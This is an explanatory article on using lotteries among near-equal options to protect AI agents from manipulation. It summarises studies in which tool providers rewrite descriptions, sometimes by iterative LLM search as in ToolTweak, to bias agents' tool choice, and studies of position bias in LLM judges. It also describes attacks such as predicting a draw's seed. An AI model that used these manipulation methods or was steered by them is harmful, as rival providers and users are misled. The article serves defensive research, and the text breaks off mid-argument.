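# Randomized tie-breaking among near-equal options as a defence against manipulation

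## Near-equal options and how wording can decide between them

An agent that uses randomized tie-breaking chooses at random among options it cannot reliably tell apart, rather than taking the one with the slightly higher score. This addresses one weakness that manipulators can exploit, which is that when two options score almost the same, anyone who controls how they are presented to the agent, including their wording and order, can often decide which one it takes.

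An agent here is any system that selects one action from several on someone's behalf. It gives each option a score, a number that estimates how good the option is, and usually follows the highest-score rule, which selects the top-scoring option however small its lead. This rule is common in software. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how a self-driving car's planner combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted sum, then picks the trajectory that scores best. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rule in many methods for steering a language model as it writes, where an external scorer rates several candidate continuations and the system keeps the top one.

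An agent's scores for its options are estimates with some error. Options are near-equal when their scores differ by less than that error. The uncertainty band is the range of scores within which the agent cannot reliably tell which option is better. In the simplest version, it runs from the top score down by the size of the error.

### A conflict between candour and confidentiality

Suppose an assistant checks a report its user has drafted and finds a wrong figure that a colleague is already relying on. The assistant can tell the colleague now, which serves candour, or tell the user first, which serves confidentiality. It scores candour at 0.71 and confidentiality at 0.70, each with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. The difference of 0.01 is a fifth of that margin, so the two options are near-equal. Under the highest-score rule, the assistant tells the colleague.

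The assistant then receives a message repeating, in warmer words, that the user shared the draft in confidence, which the assistant already knew. The score for confidentiality rises by 0.04, to 0.74, and the assistant reverses its decision and tells the user first. The new lead is 0.03, still smaller than the error, so by its own measure the assistant knows no more than before about which option is better.

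The message worked through framing, meaning any feature of presentation, such as wording, order, labels or emphasis, that does not change the options themselves. An attacker is anyone who shapes what the agent sees in order to get a particular option chosen, even without malice or technical skill. This includes an embarrassed user who would like to hear about the error first. Restricting the agent to a list of approved actions does not help, since both actions here are on the list. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) uses that term for the remaining risk that content under an attacker's control shifts the agent's decision towards one of the permitted actions.

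Conflicts of this kind are common. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) observes that written principles for AI systems inevitably conflict. In its example, a tired user asks for health advice, and accuracy, referral to a doctor and calming the patient each favour a different reply. Whoever labels one reply as "better" has ranked the principles without recording how. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) distinguishes three cases: consensus, where all relevant principles favour one answer; conflict, where at least two favour different answers; and indifference, where none is decisive. It notes that a large portion of alignment training data falls outside consensus.

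### Five interchangeable suppliers

In a second case, a purchasing agent must order a part from one of five suppliers whose prices, quality and delivery times match. A neutral catalogue describes four of the suppliers, but the fifth writes its own description.

If all five score exactly the same, the system still has to break the tie. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, survey how AI classifiers do this. Some use logic, such as favouring the category that was more frequent in the training data. Others calculate further, for instance by averaging the confidence of several networks. When those methods fail, the system falls back on an arbitrary feature, such as the lowest index number, or on a random number. Swanepoel and Corks stress that an arbitrary rule, unlike a random one, gives the same predictable result every time the tie recurs. A supplier that discovers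 that the lowest number wins can try to be listed first.

A supplier that writes its own description does not need to know the tie-breaking rule. If a few flattering adjectives add 0.01 to its score, they end the tie, and the highest-score rule gives it all of the next hundred orders. If each order were assigned at random with equal odds among the five suppliers, it would expect about twenty.

### The jump at a tie

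Let *d* be the score of confidentiality minus the score of candour, so that *d* = −0.01 before the message arrives. Under the highest-score rule, the probability that the assistant tells the user first is 0 when *d* is negative and 1 when *d* is positive. Raising the confidentiality score by 0.009 leaves this probability at 0, while raising it by 0.011 changes it to 1, as does the full 0.04. If candour had led by 0.90 to 0.70, the same 0.04 would have had no effect. A small push therefore matters only when the scores are nearly tied, and the closer they are, the smaller the push needed to change the probability from 0 to 1.

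Karmakar and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each score by up to *ε*. If *ε* exceeds half the top option's lead, some shift within that limit changes the selection completely, because the attacker can lower the leader while raising the runner-up. In the assistant's case, any *ε* above 0.005 is enough. Karmakar and colleagues measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of odds give to any group of outcomes, and here it reaches its maximum of 1.

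Some rules compare options in pairs, discount each comparison by the uncertainty of the scores, and turn the results into odds that vary smoothly. Under these rules, the change in the odds is provably at most a constant times the size of the push, so a tiny push has at most a tiny effect. The constant falls as the rule becomes more random and as the stated uncertainty grows, and it rises with the number of options. With many options and little randomness, the bound can exceed 1, and it then places no limit on the change.

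More careful scoring does not stop the choice from jumping between near-equal options. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) show in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* that a system can have very stable scores and still make very unstable choices, because taking the maximum is what they call "extremely discontinuous". They study the effect of removing one example from a classifier's training data, which is very different from a persuasive message. But the discontinuity is in the step from scores to choice, so it applies no matter what changed the scores.

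One remedy is to return a set of candidates when the top scores are close. As *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) explains, a small disturbance that would have pushed a case across the boundary then doesn't change the answer, because the set already contains the classes on both sides. A classifier can return the whole set, but the assistant must speak to somebody first, so it needs a way to reduce the set to one action.

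An older and more general form of this difficulty appears in the medieval story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay. Leslie Lamport's *Buridan's Principle* (2016) argues that if the ass's later position is a continuous function of where it starts, a range of starting points leads to starvation. It concludes that no device can turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a bounded time. A program that compares two stored numbers avoids the delay because its inputs are already discrete, but when the numbers are nearly equal, a small change in either can reverse its choice.

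### Why two options come out nearly equal

A gap of 0.01 can arise in different ways, and the case for a lottery is not equally good in all of them.

The suppliers are truly equal in value, and further research would reveal no difference that matters. Choosing by lottery therefore loses no value, and philosophers generally accept that a rational agent may pick, meaning select one without a reason to prefer it.

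Options can also appear nearly equal because of measurement error, when one is better but the agent's estimates are too coarse to show which. If the assistant could learn how the colleague intends to use the figure, the true scores might turn out to be 0.75 and 0.66. A lottery will sometimes pick the worse option, so gathering more information is better when time allows.

The hardest cases involve values with no common scale. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies to AI the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that liberty, equality, mercy, loyalty, honesty and other values have no common measure by which to rank them, so no weighting of them is the correct one. Suppose the assistant's scores combine honesty and loyalty. Telling the colleague rates 0.95 for honesty and 0.47 for loyalty, while telling the user first rates 0.45 and 0.95. Equal weights give the earlier scores of 0.71 and 0.70.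 Weighting honesty at 48 per cent and loyalty at 52 gives 0.70 and 0.71, which reverses the ranking. Nobody can defend either ranking without a reason to prefer one of these weightings to the other.

In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) argues that a choice is hard when neither option is better and the two are not equal either. Her test is to improve one option slightly. For example, someone may find that neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastes better to them. Whipped cream definitely improves the pie, yet they may still find neither dessert better. If the sorbet and the original pie had been equal, the improved pie would have to taste better than the sorbet. Chang calls such options "on a par". Wang calls them "incommensurable", a word Chang uses only for options that lack a common unit of value. The lack of a common unit does not by itself make a choice hard. No unit measures what an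 apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement plainly adds more.

The same test separates the two running cases. Cutting a supplier's price by one cent makes that supplier the best choice, but making it slightly easier for the assistant to reach the user may leave the conflict between candour and confidentiality just as hard.

The scores alone do not show which situation the agent is in. Wang argues that a single score presupposes that every pair of options is either ranked or equal, so an agent built on one cannot represent anything else. Measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities does not help, since equality and plain uncertainty also produce an even spread. Wang tentatively suggests running many scorers with slightly different weights. If they all scored one option highest, that would indicate a preference. If they all scored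 the options equally, that would indicate indifference, and if their rankings conflicted, that would indicate a hard choice. Wang has not tested this idea. It also depends on someone having decided that all the weightings are permissible, because the rankings would conflict in the same way if one weighting were right and the designers did not know which.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts the values involved, and that AI systems should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people. Her view is an objection to the highest-score rule, but also a reason to doubt that a lottery should replace it when the stakes are high and a person can be consulted.

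### Framing is not evidence

New evidence should influence the choice. If the message had reported that the colleague will send the wrong figure to a client in ten minutes, the score for candour might have risen to 0.90. The lead would then be 0.20, four times the error, and the assistant should tell the colleague without a lottery. A defence that made the agent ignore such evidence would do more harm than the manipulation.

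Researchers isolate the effect of wording by keeping the facts fixed and changing how they are presented. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) gives language models the same new information about patients who compete for treatment, once in neutral and once in moralized terms. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrite everyday dilemmas from another point of view while keeping the underlying conflict constant, and report that changed verdicts are concentrated in the ambiguous cases. Any difference in a model's answers to the paired versions, beyond its ordinary variation from run to run, is the effect of presentation.

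An agent in the middle of a task sees only one version of the text, and even an outsider cannot always tell which details are morally relevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) acknowledges that moral irrelevance is highly subjective and depends on context. For example, "I would be humiliated if she heard it from you" is both a plea and a statement about consequences. An attacker can even manipulate the agent with true and relevant facts, by supplying only those that favour one side.

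A practical advantage of a lottery is that the agent doesn't have to sort messages into framing and evidence. It needs a reasonably accurate estimate of its own error, and then it ignores differences smaller than that, whatever caused them. The drawback is that it also ignores small pieces of real evidence. A true and relevant fact worth 0.02 would not change the odds, at least if every option in the lottery has the same chance.

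### What a lottery would have to settle

The proposal is to keep the highest-score rule when one option clearly leads and to use a lottery, a choice made by chance with stated odds, when options are near-equal. With equal odds, the assistant tells the user first with probability 0.5 both before and after the message arrives, so the message has no effect on the choice. Measured by the assistant's original scores, the lottery lowers the average score of the chosen option by half of 0.01, or 0.005. It also gives the attacker an even chance of success even without the message, which the highest-score rule would have denied, so it may be a poor choice for a single important decision.

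Much depends on which options enter the lottery. If the band for entry is too narrow, wording can still decide between near-equal options, and if it is too wide, the lottery includes options that are really worse. A message can also push an option outside the band. For example, a message strong enough to raise confidentiality's score by 0.07, to 0.77, would leave candour 0.06 behind and exclude it.

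The lottery need not give every option that enters it the same probability. Game theorists call a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities a mixed strategy, and they have methods for finding the probabilities that leave an opponent the least to gain. Favouring options with higher scores loses less value than using equal probabilities, but it also gives an attacker more reason to manipulate the scores.

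Somebody then has to make the draw, the single random event that settles the lottery. Computers usually compute a draw from a starting number called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw. If the fifth supplier learns the seed in advance, it can predict which orders it will win. If the user can ask the assistant again after an unwelcome result, they can keep asking until they get one they like. And when the assistant tells the colleague who heard about the error a day late that a lottery decided the matter, the colleague will want a way to check that it did.

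## How strongly presentation steers language-model agents

Language-model agents face near-equal options whenever several software tools could do the same job. A tool here is an outside program, such as a weather service or an email checker, that the agent can call while working on a user's request. The agent usually sees only the tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of required inputs. The tool's provider writes the name and description, just as the fifth supplier writes its own catalogue entry.

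### Two copies of one tool

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested models on pairs of tools that worked identically. They took requests from a public benchmark that needed only one tool, added a copy of that tool, and edited only the copy's description. They ran each request with the tools in both orders, for a total of 516 test cases, and counted how often the model correctly called the original and the copy. A model could call both, so the two rates can add up to more than 100 per cent.

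Adding one sentence, which claimed that the tool was the most effective available and urged the agent to use it, led both models to use the edited copy over seven times as often as the original. GPT-4.1 called the edited copy correctly in 78.3 per cent of cases and the original in 10.5 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the rates were 66.9 and 8.5 per cent. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven for both models.

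Other edits worked on one model but hardly at all on the other. When a tool's description named a famous company or person as its developer, user or admirer, GPT-4.1 used it 9 to 44 per cent more than the original, but Qwen2.5-7B used it at most 6 per cent more. Across ten models, assertive wording alone beat the original description by 81.8 to 7.3 per cent. The combined edits, which had done best on the first two models, won by only 56.3 to 18.3 per cent.

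Users lost almost nothing in these tests. GPT-4.1 handled 78.9 per cent of requests correctly when one copy's description included the assertive sentence, compared with 81.0 per cent when the two descriptions were identical. The provider of the unedited copy bore the loss, so user complaints would be unlikely to expose the manipulation.

Order mattered even without any edit. Given two copies with the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. But the names of the copies ended in 1 and 2, so part of this preference may be for the lower number.

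### ToolTweak and a market of similar tools

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied the same weakness in a marketplace of competing tools. Their attacker is a legitimate tool provider. The provider can rewrite its tool's name and description but not the list of inputs, and it can read every rival's entry. It may not know which language model the agents use, but the platform gives it a sample of users' requests and figures on how often agents choose each tool.

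The attack works by trial and error. A language model writes a new name and description for the attacker's tool, the agent handles a batch of requests with that tool among its options, and the attacker records how often the agent picks it. The model then writes another version based on all the earlier ones and their results. After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the version that did best. Sneh and colleagues compare this to ordinary sellers testing different product pages.

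Sneh and colleagues ran the attack on ten tasks, including weather forecasts and language detection, with five real services and 100 requests for each task. The tasks came from BiasBusters, a concurrent study of bias in tool selection. They randomized the order of the tools so that position could not favour the attacker. Each of six models served as both the attacker's writer and the agent. For comparison, they also added a fixed passage of praise, adapted from Faghih and colleagues, to each tool's description.

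The table gives the percentage of requests for which the agent chose the promoted tool, averaged over all tools and tasks. In the columns marked "paraphrased", the agent's own model first rewrote every description in neutral language as a defence. In the column marked "adapted", the attacker ran its ten rounds against an agent that already used this defence.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | ToolTweak, adapted | Fixed praise | Fixed praise, paraphrased |
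| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat | 20 | 82 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19 | 74 | 63 | 68 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20 | 51 | 33 | 45 | 89 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19 | 49 | 30 | 38 | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 46 | 34 | 47 | 61 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 34 | 27 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

ToolTweak raised the selection rate for every model, from about 20 per cent to between 34 and 82 per cent. Fixed praise raised it further on five of the six models, so an attacker doesn't need an automated search to exploit an undefended agent.

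The ToolTweak figures are somewhat inflated, because the best of ten noisy measurements tends to be too high. With 100 requests per round, chance alone could make a true rate of 20 per cent look like about 26 per cent. Those six points are a small part of most of the rises in the table, but a large part of Llama's.

Sneh and colleagues report that the agents had strong favourites before any attack, even though the first column shows 20 per cent. Five shares that add up to 100 per cent always average 20, however unequal they are. Under the highest-score rule, those favourites may still have led by very little, and we cannot tell from a rise to 82 per cent how far the new description moved the agent's estimate.

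A lottery with equal odds would have kept each tool's share of selections near 20 per cent only if the rivals stayed inside the uncertainty band despite the new description's effect on the agent's ratings. Neither tool study measured the size of that effect.

An attacker can do much of this without access to the target agent. DeepSeek Chat chose the promoted tool about 60 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote the description, while agents based on Gemini and Llama mostly chose it between 20 and 40 per cent of the time. When the attacker saw neither users' requests nor rival tools, the promoted tool was still selected around 60 per cent of the time, compared with around 80 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge.

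### Paraphrasing and filtering

Paraphrasing worked well against fixed praise. It cut the selection rate for Grok 3 Mini from 89 to 23 per cent and brought the rates for Gemini and Llama almost back to their levels without an attack. It was less effective against ToolTweak, which still got GPT-OSS-20B to select the promoted tool 63 per cent of the time. When the attacker adapted to the defence, paraphrasing no longer protected Llama or Qwen at all.

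One likely reason is that the defence rewrites descriptions but leaves names alone. Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influence selection, and that two identical tools whose names differed only in a final 1 or 2 had drastically different selection rates. Neutral rewording also can't verify factual claims. "The unbeatable choice for accuracy" can become "provides accurate results", which may still be false.

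Their other defence is meant to keep manipulative descriptions out of the marketplace by checking their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity can expose attacks made of strange strings of characters, but ToolTweak's descriptions are fluent prose, and on average they were less surprising than the originals. The two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, so no simple threshold could separate them. According to the paper's abstract, both defences reduce bias, but the results support that claim only for paraphrasing. The manipulated descriptions were also much longer than the originals, and Sneh and colleagues suggest that a filter using length and perplexity together might work, though they did not build one.

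### Swapping the order of two answers

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers to a question is better. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't change their content, so it tests the effect of framing alone.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to the answer shown first. On a set of conversational questions, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69 per cent of the time. Newer models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had one of 0.083. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which could have affected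 these figures.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same items again. It made the same order-dependent choice each time. An agent that estimated its error only by repeating the same comparison would miss the effect of order and set its uncertainty band too narrow.

An answer's extra length, by contrast, had little effect on the verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yet Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used a tool more when its description was longer, so the effect of a feature can depend on the kind of choice.

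The direction of the order effect also varies. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 comparisons and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 comparisons and the first in 27, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the second in 68 and the first in 38. On the conversational questions used by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041. A designer therefore can't measure a model's bias once and subtract the same amount on every task.

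Zhang and colleagues also give a formula that shows why order should matter most when two options are close. Let *θ* be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B on their merits, and let *β* be its preference for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B are 2(*θ* + *β*) when A comes first and 2(*θ* − *β*) when A comes second. Swapping the answers changes which one the judge is more likely to choose exactly when *β* is larger than *θ* in absolute value. Even a slight position bias can therefore determine the more likely choice between equal answers, but it can't reverse a strong preference on the merits.

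They estimate *β* at about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For two answers of equal merit, ignoring ties, the formula gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1 in favour of the second answer. Verdicts from only one order cannot separate a judge's preference between the answers from the effect of their position, because the formula contains only the sum of the two.

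### Close pairs and distant pairs

The formula assumes that position shifts every comparison by the same amount. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested whether order matters more when the gap in quality is small. They used 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. They had six models compare pairs from each set in both orders, then divided the pairs into quarters by the gap between the human ratings.

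The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed when the order changed, for the quarter with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest.

| Judge | School texts, smallest gaps | School texts, largest gaps | Essays, smallest gaps | Essays, largest gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28 | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 | 4 | 38 | 16 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30 | 8 | 35 | 6 |
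| Ministral-3-14B | 27 | 3 | 23 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91 | 54 | 81 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43 | 4 | 22 | 5 |

In all twelve comparisons, verdicts changed more often for close pairs than for distant ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports, from earlier research, that order bias is strongest when the difference in quality is small. The judges in the table are mostly small models, and the gaps come from human ratings, which may not match the differences between a model's own scores.

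Norman and colleagues offer weaker evidence on the same point. Among 16 of their judges, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9 per cent on the conversational questions to 17 per cent on a harder set with objectively correct answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share of their verdicts on the harder set. Difficulty is also a poor substitute for a measured gap in quality between the answers, because a hard question may have one right answer and one badly wrong one.

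Brocai and Becker do not regard reversals between close pairs as a serious fault, because they want to rank many texts from many comparisons, and which of two similar texts wins a given comparison matters little to that ranking. Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 91 per cent of the closest school texts, yet its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano.

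That reassurance does not apply to an agent that makes one choice and acts on it. It has no later comparisons to correct the first, and an attacker who controls the order can bias every choice in the same direction. In the cases where GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it had favoured the text shown first 97 per cent of the time for the school texts but only 3 per cent of the time for the essays. An attacker who knew the type of material could therefore know which position to seek.

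In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models acted as judges, comparing 29 pairs of good answers and also scoring each answer separately 50 times. The average gap between the scores in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale where a single score had a margin of error of 1.2 points. Most of the pairs were therefore near-equal by the judges' own scores, but the judges still picked winners. When they judged the same pair repeatedly, an average of about 14 per cent of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair, and for one pair 56 per cent did.

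Yagubyan then reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning. Across ten of the questions and both judges, the new wording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because each majority came from only 20 trials. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the first answer in 21 of the 29 pairs, although Yagubyan concedes that it may have been favouring text generated by the same model.

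A model's stated confidence is not a reliable sign of whether a choice is close. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and saw each pair in both orders. In about 75 per cent of the pairs that ended in a tie, the model was more than 95 per cent confident in both verdicts, even though they contradicted each other.

### From tools to value conflicts

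The tool experiments show that presentation can determine which of several equivalent products an agent chooses. The judging experiments show that the order of the options matters more when they are closer in quality. Neither set of experiments involves a conflict of values like the assistant's.

The sevenfold effect of a single sentence probably won't carry over unchanged to the assistant's case. Two copies of a tool differ only in their descriptions, so even a weak preference for confident wording can decide which one the agent picks. The assistant also has facts to consider about the error, the colleague and the promise of confidentiality. Training may have given it a settled view of such cases, in which case it could prefer one option too strongly for wording to change its choice.

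Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide more direct evidence. When they rewrote dilemmas, models' verdicts changed mainly in the ambiguous cases, as one would expect if wording decides between near-equal options. But a model's scores may be far apart on a dilemma that people disagree about, and a model may be undecided about one that people find easy. On the two ethics questions in Yagubyan's set, one judge never varied and the other went against its own majority 27 per cent of the time. Those judges were assessing written answers, however, and two questions are too few to support a general claim.

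Presentation can also change choices that are not close. The survey on reward modelling describes maths problems with a single correct answer, in which words such as "more" or "less" drew models towards the answer the word suggested, although the questions were logically equivalent. In Brocai and Becker's tests, order changed between 3 and 16 per cent of verdicts on the most distant pairs, even with Gemma-3-4B excluded. A lottery limited to near-equal options would not prevent these reversals.

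A tool provider also gets usage figures from thousands of requests and can keep improving its description, while the embarrassed user has one conversation. A more determined user could rehearse the message on another copy of the same model. ToolTweak's success across different models suggests that even a similar model might work for this.

In the assistant's example, the size of the push and the margin of error were both assumptions, and none of the tool or judging experiments measured either for a value conflict. To measure them, researchers could first have a model score both actions many times under neutral wording, which would give the gap between the scores and its ordinary variation. They could then reword the case without changing its facts and count how often the choice reverses at each size of gap. This would also show how often the push exceeds the uncertainty band.

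## When a random choice beats a fixed rule

If nobody is trying to influence an agent, a lottery can't improve its choices on average. A lottery's expected value is the average of its options' values, weighted by their odds. The assistant scored candour at 0.71 and confidentiality at 0.70, so by its own estimates a lottery with equal odds is worth 0.705. Increasing the odds of candour raises that value, but never above the 0.71 that the assistant gets by choosing candour outright.

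Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out the general argument. It assumes an agent that assigns a probability to each way the world might be and rates each action by its expected value. The value of a lottery is then the average of its options' values, weighted by their odds, so it can't exceed the value of the best option. Uncertainty about the world doesn't change this, because the probabilities already account for it. On this view, a coin toss is acceptable only when the best options are exactly tied, and even then it is no better than a fixed rule such as alphabetical order.

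Randomized methods sometimes outperform fixed ones in practice. In *Worse Than Random* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives the example of a combination lock with 160,000 possible settings. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 forever will almost certainly never open the lock, while one that tries settings at random eventually will. But a program that works through the settings in order needs about half as many attempts on average as the random one, because it never repeats itself. Random guessing looked good only in comparison with the first program. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows why a fixed rule does worse than chance can generally use that knowledge to build a better fixed rule. He makes an exception for adversaries, since a random choice can stop an intelligent opponent from using their intelligence against you.

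### Matching pennies and the minimax argument

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Icard's version is a simplified penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper saves if both players go the same way and the kicker scores otherwise. If the kicker has gone right three times in a row, the goalkeeper may expect right again. But the kicker may foresee this and go left, and the goalkeeper may foresee that too, so neither can settle on a side by reasoning this way.

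An agent that tries to outguess a manipulator has the same problem. Suppose designers trained the assistant to choose whichever option a warm message argues against. A user who knew this and wanted confidentiality would write a warm plea for candour.

A mixed strategy avoids the guessing. If the kicker goes left with probability *p*, a goalkeeper who knows *p*, but not where the next kick will go, dives towards the more likely side and saves with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. At *p* = 0.7 the goalkeeper saves 70 per cent of kicks. The save rate is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where half the kicks score whatever the goalkeeper does. Game theorists call this choice of odds minimax, because it minimizes the most the opponent can gain.

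The goalkeeper can do the same calculation and hold the kicker to one half. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees are always equal when each has finitely many actions, one's gain is the other's loss, and both may randomize. A kicker who follows a fixed rule that the goalkeeper knows can't guarantee a single goal.

The expected-value argument fails here because it assumes that the world stays the same however the agent makes its choice. Icard states this assumption and notes that an adversary who learns the agent's strategy before acting violates it. Against such a goalkeeper, "always left" and "always right" both score 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin scores 0.5, which is higher than their average, because the goalkeeper can respond to the odds but not to the result of the toss.

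Some decision theorists aren't persuaded that a player should choose at random. Icard cites Kadane and Larkey, who argued in 1982 that a player should treat an opponent like any other uncertain part of the world. If the kicker thinks the goalkeeper is even slightly more likely to dive left, going right is strictly better than tossing a coin. If the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, the kicker scores half the time with any strategy, so tossing a coin has no advantage. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, reviews several attempts to justify choosing at random and concludes that they all have difficult consequences.

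These objections are strongest when neither player knows the other's method. A designer who builds one rule into thousands of copies of an agent is in a weaker position, because attackers can study the rule and respond to it. In the ToolTweak experiments, the attacker saw how often agents chose its tool and rewrote the description accordingly. This is close to the case where the opponent learns the strategy first, and Icard accepts that randomizing is clearly better in that case.

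### Losing by always following the leader

A fixed rule can lose repeatedly even when it takes past results into account. Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B in each round, then finds out how much each would have lost. It follows the natural rule of choosing the option with the smaller total loss so far. In the first round, A loses 0.5 and B loses 0. In the second, A loses 0 and B loses 1. In the third, A loses 1 and B loses 0, and the losses keep alternating this way in later rounds.

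| Round | Total loss of A so far | Total loss of B so far | Rule chooses | Loss of A this round | Loss of B this round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | either | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | A | 1 | 0 |

From the second round on, the rule chooses the losing option every time. Over 100 such rounds it loses 100, while a fair coin loses 50 on average. The pattern depends on near ties. The leader is never ahead by more than 0.5, so a single loss of 1 always reverses the order. A supplier could produce a similar pattern by working carefully until it became the agent's favourite and then cutting corners.

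Always choosing A or always choosing B would also have lost only 50 over those 100 rounds, so the coin has no advantage on this sequence. The coin helps when an opponent sets the losses to exploit the agent's rule. If the agent always chooses A, the opponent can make A lose every round. The opponent can do the same to any fixed rule it knows, however elaborate, by working out the next choice in advance. If exactly one option loses 1 in each round, a fair coin loses in half the rounds on average, whatever sequence the opponent prepares.

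### What the attacker must not be able to do

A random choice protects against manipulation only if the attacker must act before the draw and cannot predict it. In matching pennies, an opponent who moves first wins half the time against a fair coin, but one who sees the coin land, or can calculate how it will land, wins every time, even though the coin is still fair.

Programmers have broken the second condition in real contests. A comment on *Can noise have power?* (2014), an online discussion of randomized methods, describes an entry in the first computer rock-paper-scissors tournament that worked out the random number generator's internal state and played whatever would beat the generator's next throw.

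When both conditions hold and *n* options have equal odds, an attacker who could nearly always have got their preferred result under the highest-score rule succeeds with probability 1/*n*. But an attacker who would have failed under that rule gets the same chance, as the embarrassed user does even without sending a message. The lottery therefore reduces an attacker's chances only if the attacker would otherwise have succeeded more often than 1 time in *n*.

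A purchasing agent doesn't need randomness just to keep flattering adjectives from deciding between near-equal suppliers. It could always choose the supplier whose name comes first in the alphabet. But a supplier could learn that rule and change its name, whereas learning how a lottery works wouldn't tell it which orders it will win.

### Does it matter who wins a near tie?

One might object that an attacker who changes which near-equal option is chosen does almost no harm, because the options are by definition almost equally good. If candour is better than confidentiality by only 0.01, preventing that loss hardly justifies a new decision procedure.

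But the scores may leave out part of the harm. A tool can answer requests as well as its rivals while recording everything its users ask, and an agent that scores only the answers won't detect this. Other people can also bear the loss, as the provider of the unedited tool did in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. And if manipulation works, other providers have a reason to try it.

Repetition also favours the lottery when harm grows faster than the number of decisions. Four of a buyer's five suppliers will survive losing an occasional order, for example, but if all four lose every order for a year they may close, leaving the buyer dependent on the fifth. When harm grows only in proportion to the number of decisions, repetition magnifies the losses from both a fixed rule and a lottery. If the worse option is 0.02 worse, an attacker who wins a thousand such decisions causes the user a total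 loss of 20, while a fair lottery would have caused a loss of 10, but the lottery also repeats its mistakes in decisions that nobody attacked.

Two options whose scores differ by 0.01 may differ by more in true value. An attacker who knows more than the agent can look for cases where the true gap is larger.

### How common attacks must be

The following model, developed for this reference, estimates how often attacks must occur before a lottery is worth using. An agent repeatedly chooses between two near-equal options, one of which is truly better by *g*. Without interference, the highest-score rule picks the better option with probability *c*, somewhat above 1/2. An attacker interferes in a share *a* of decisions, always pushes the worse option, and always succeeds against the highest-score rule. Whenever the attacker's option is chosen, it also does some harm *x* that the scores omit. The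 lottery picks each option with probability 1/2.

In a decision without an attack, the lottery picks the better option with probability 1/2 instead of *c*, so it costs (*c* − 1/2)*g* on average. In a decision with an attack, the highest-score rule always loses *g* + *x*, and the lottery loses it half the time, which saves (*g* + *x*)/2. The lottery does better overall when its savings exceed its costs:

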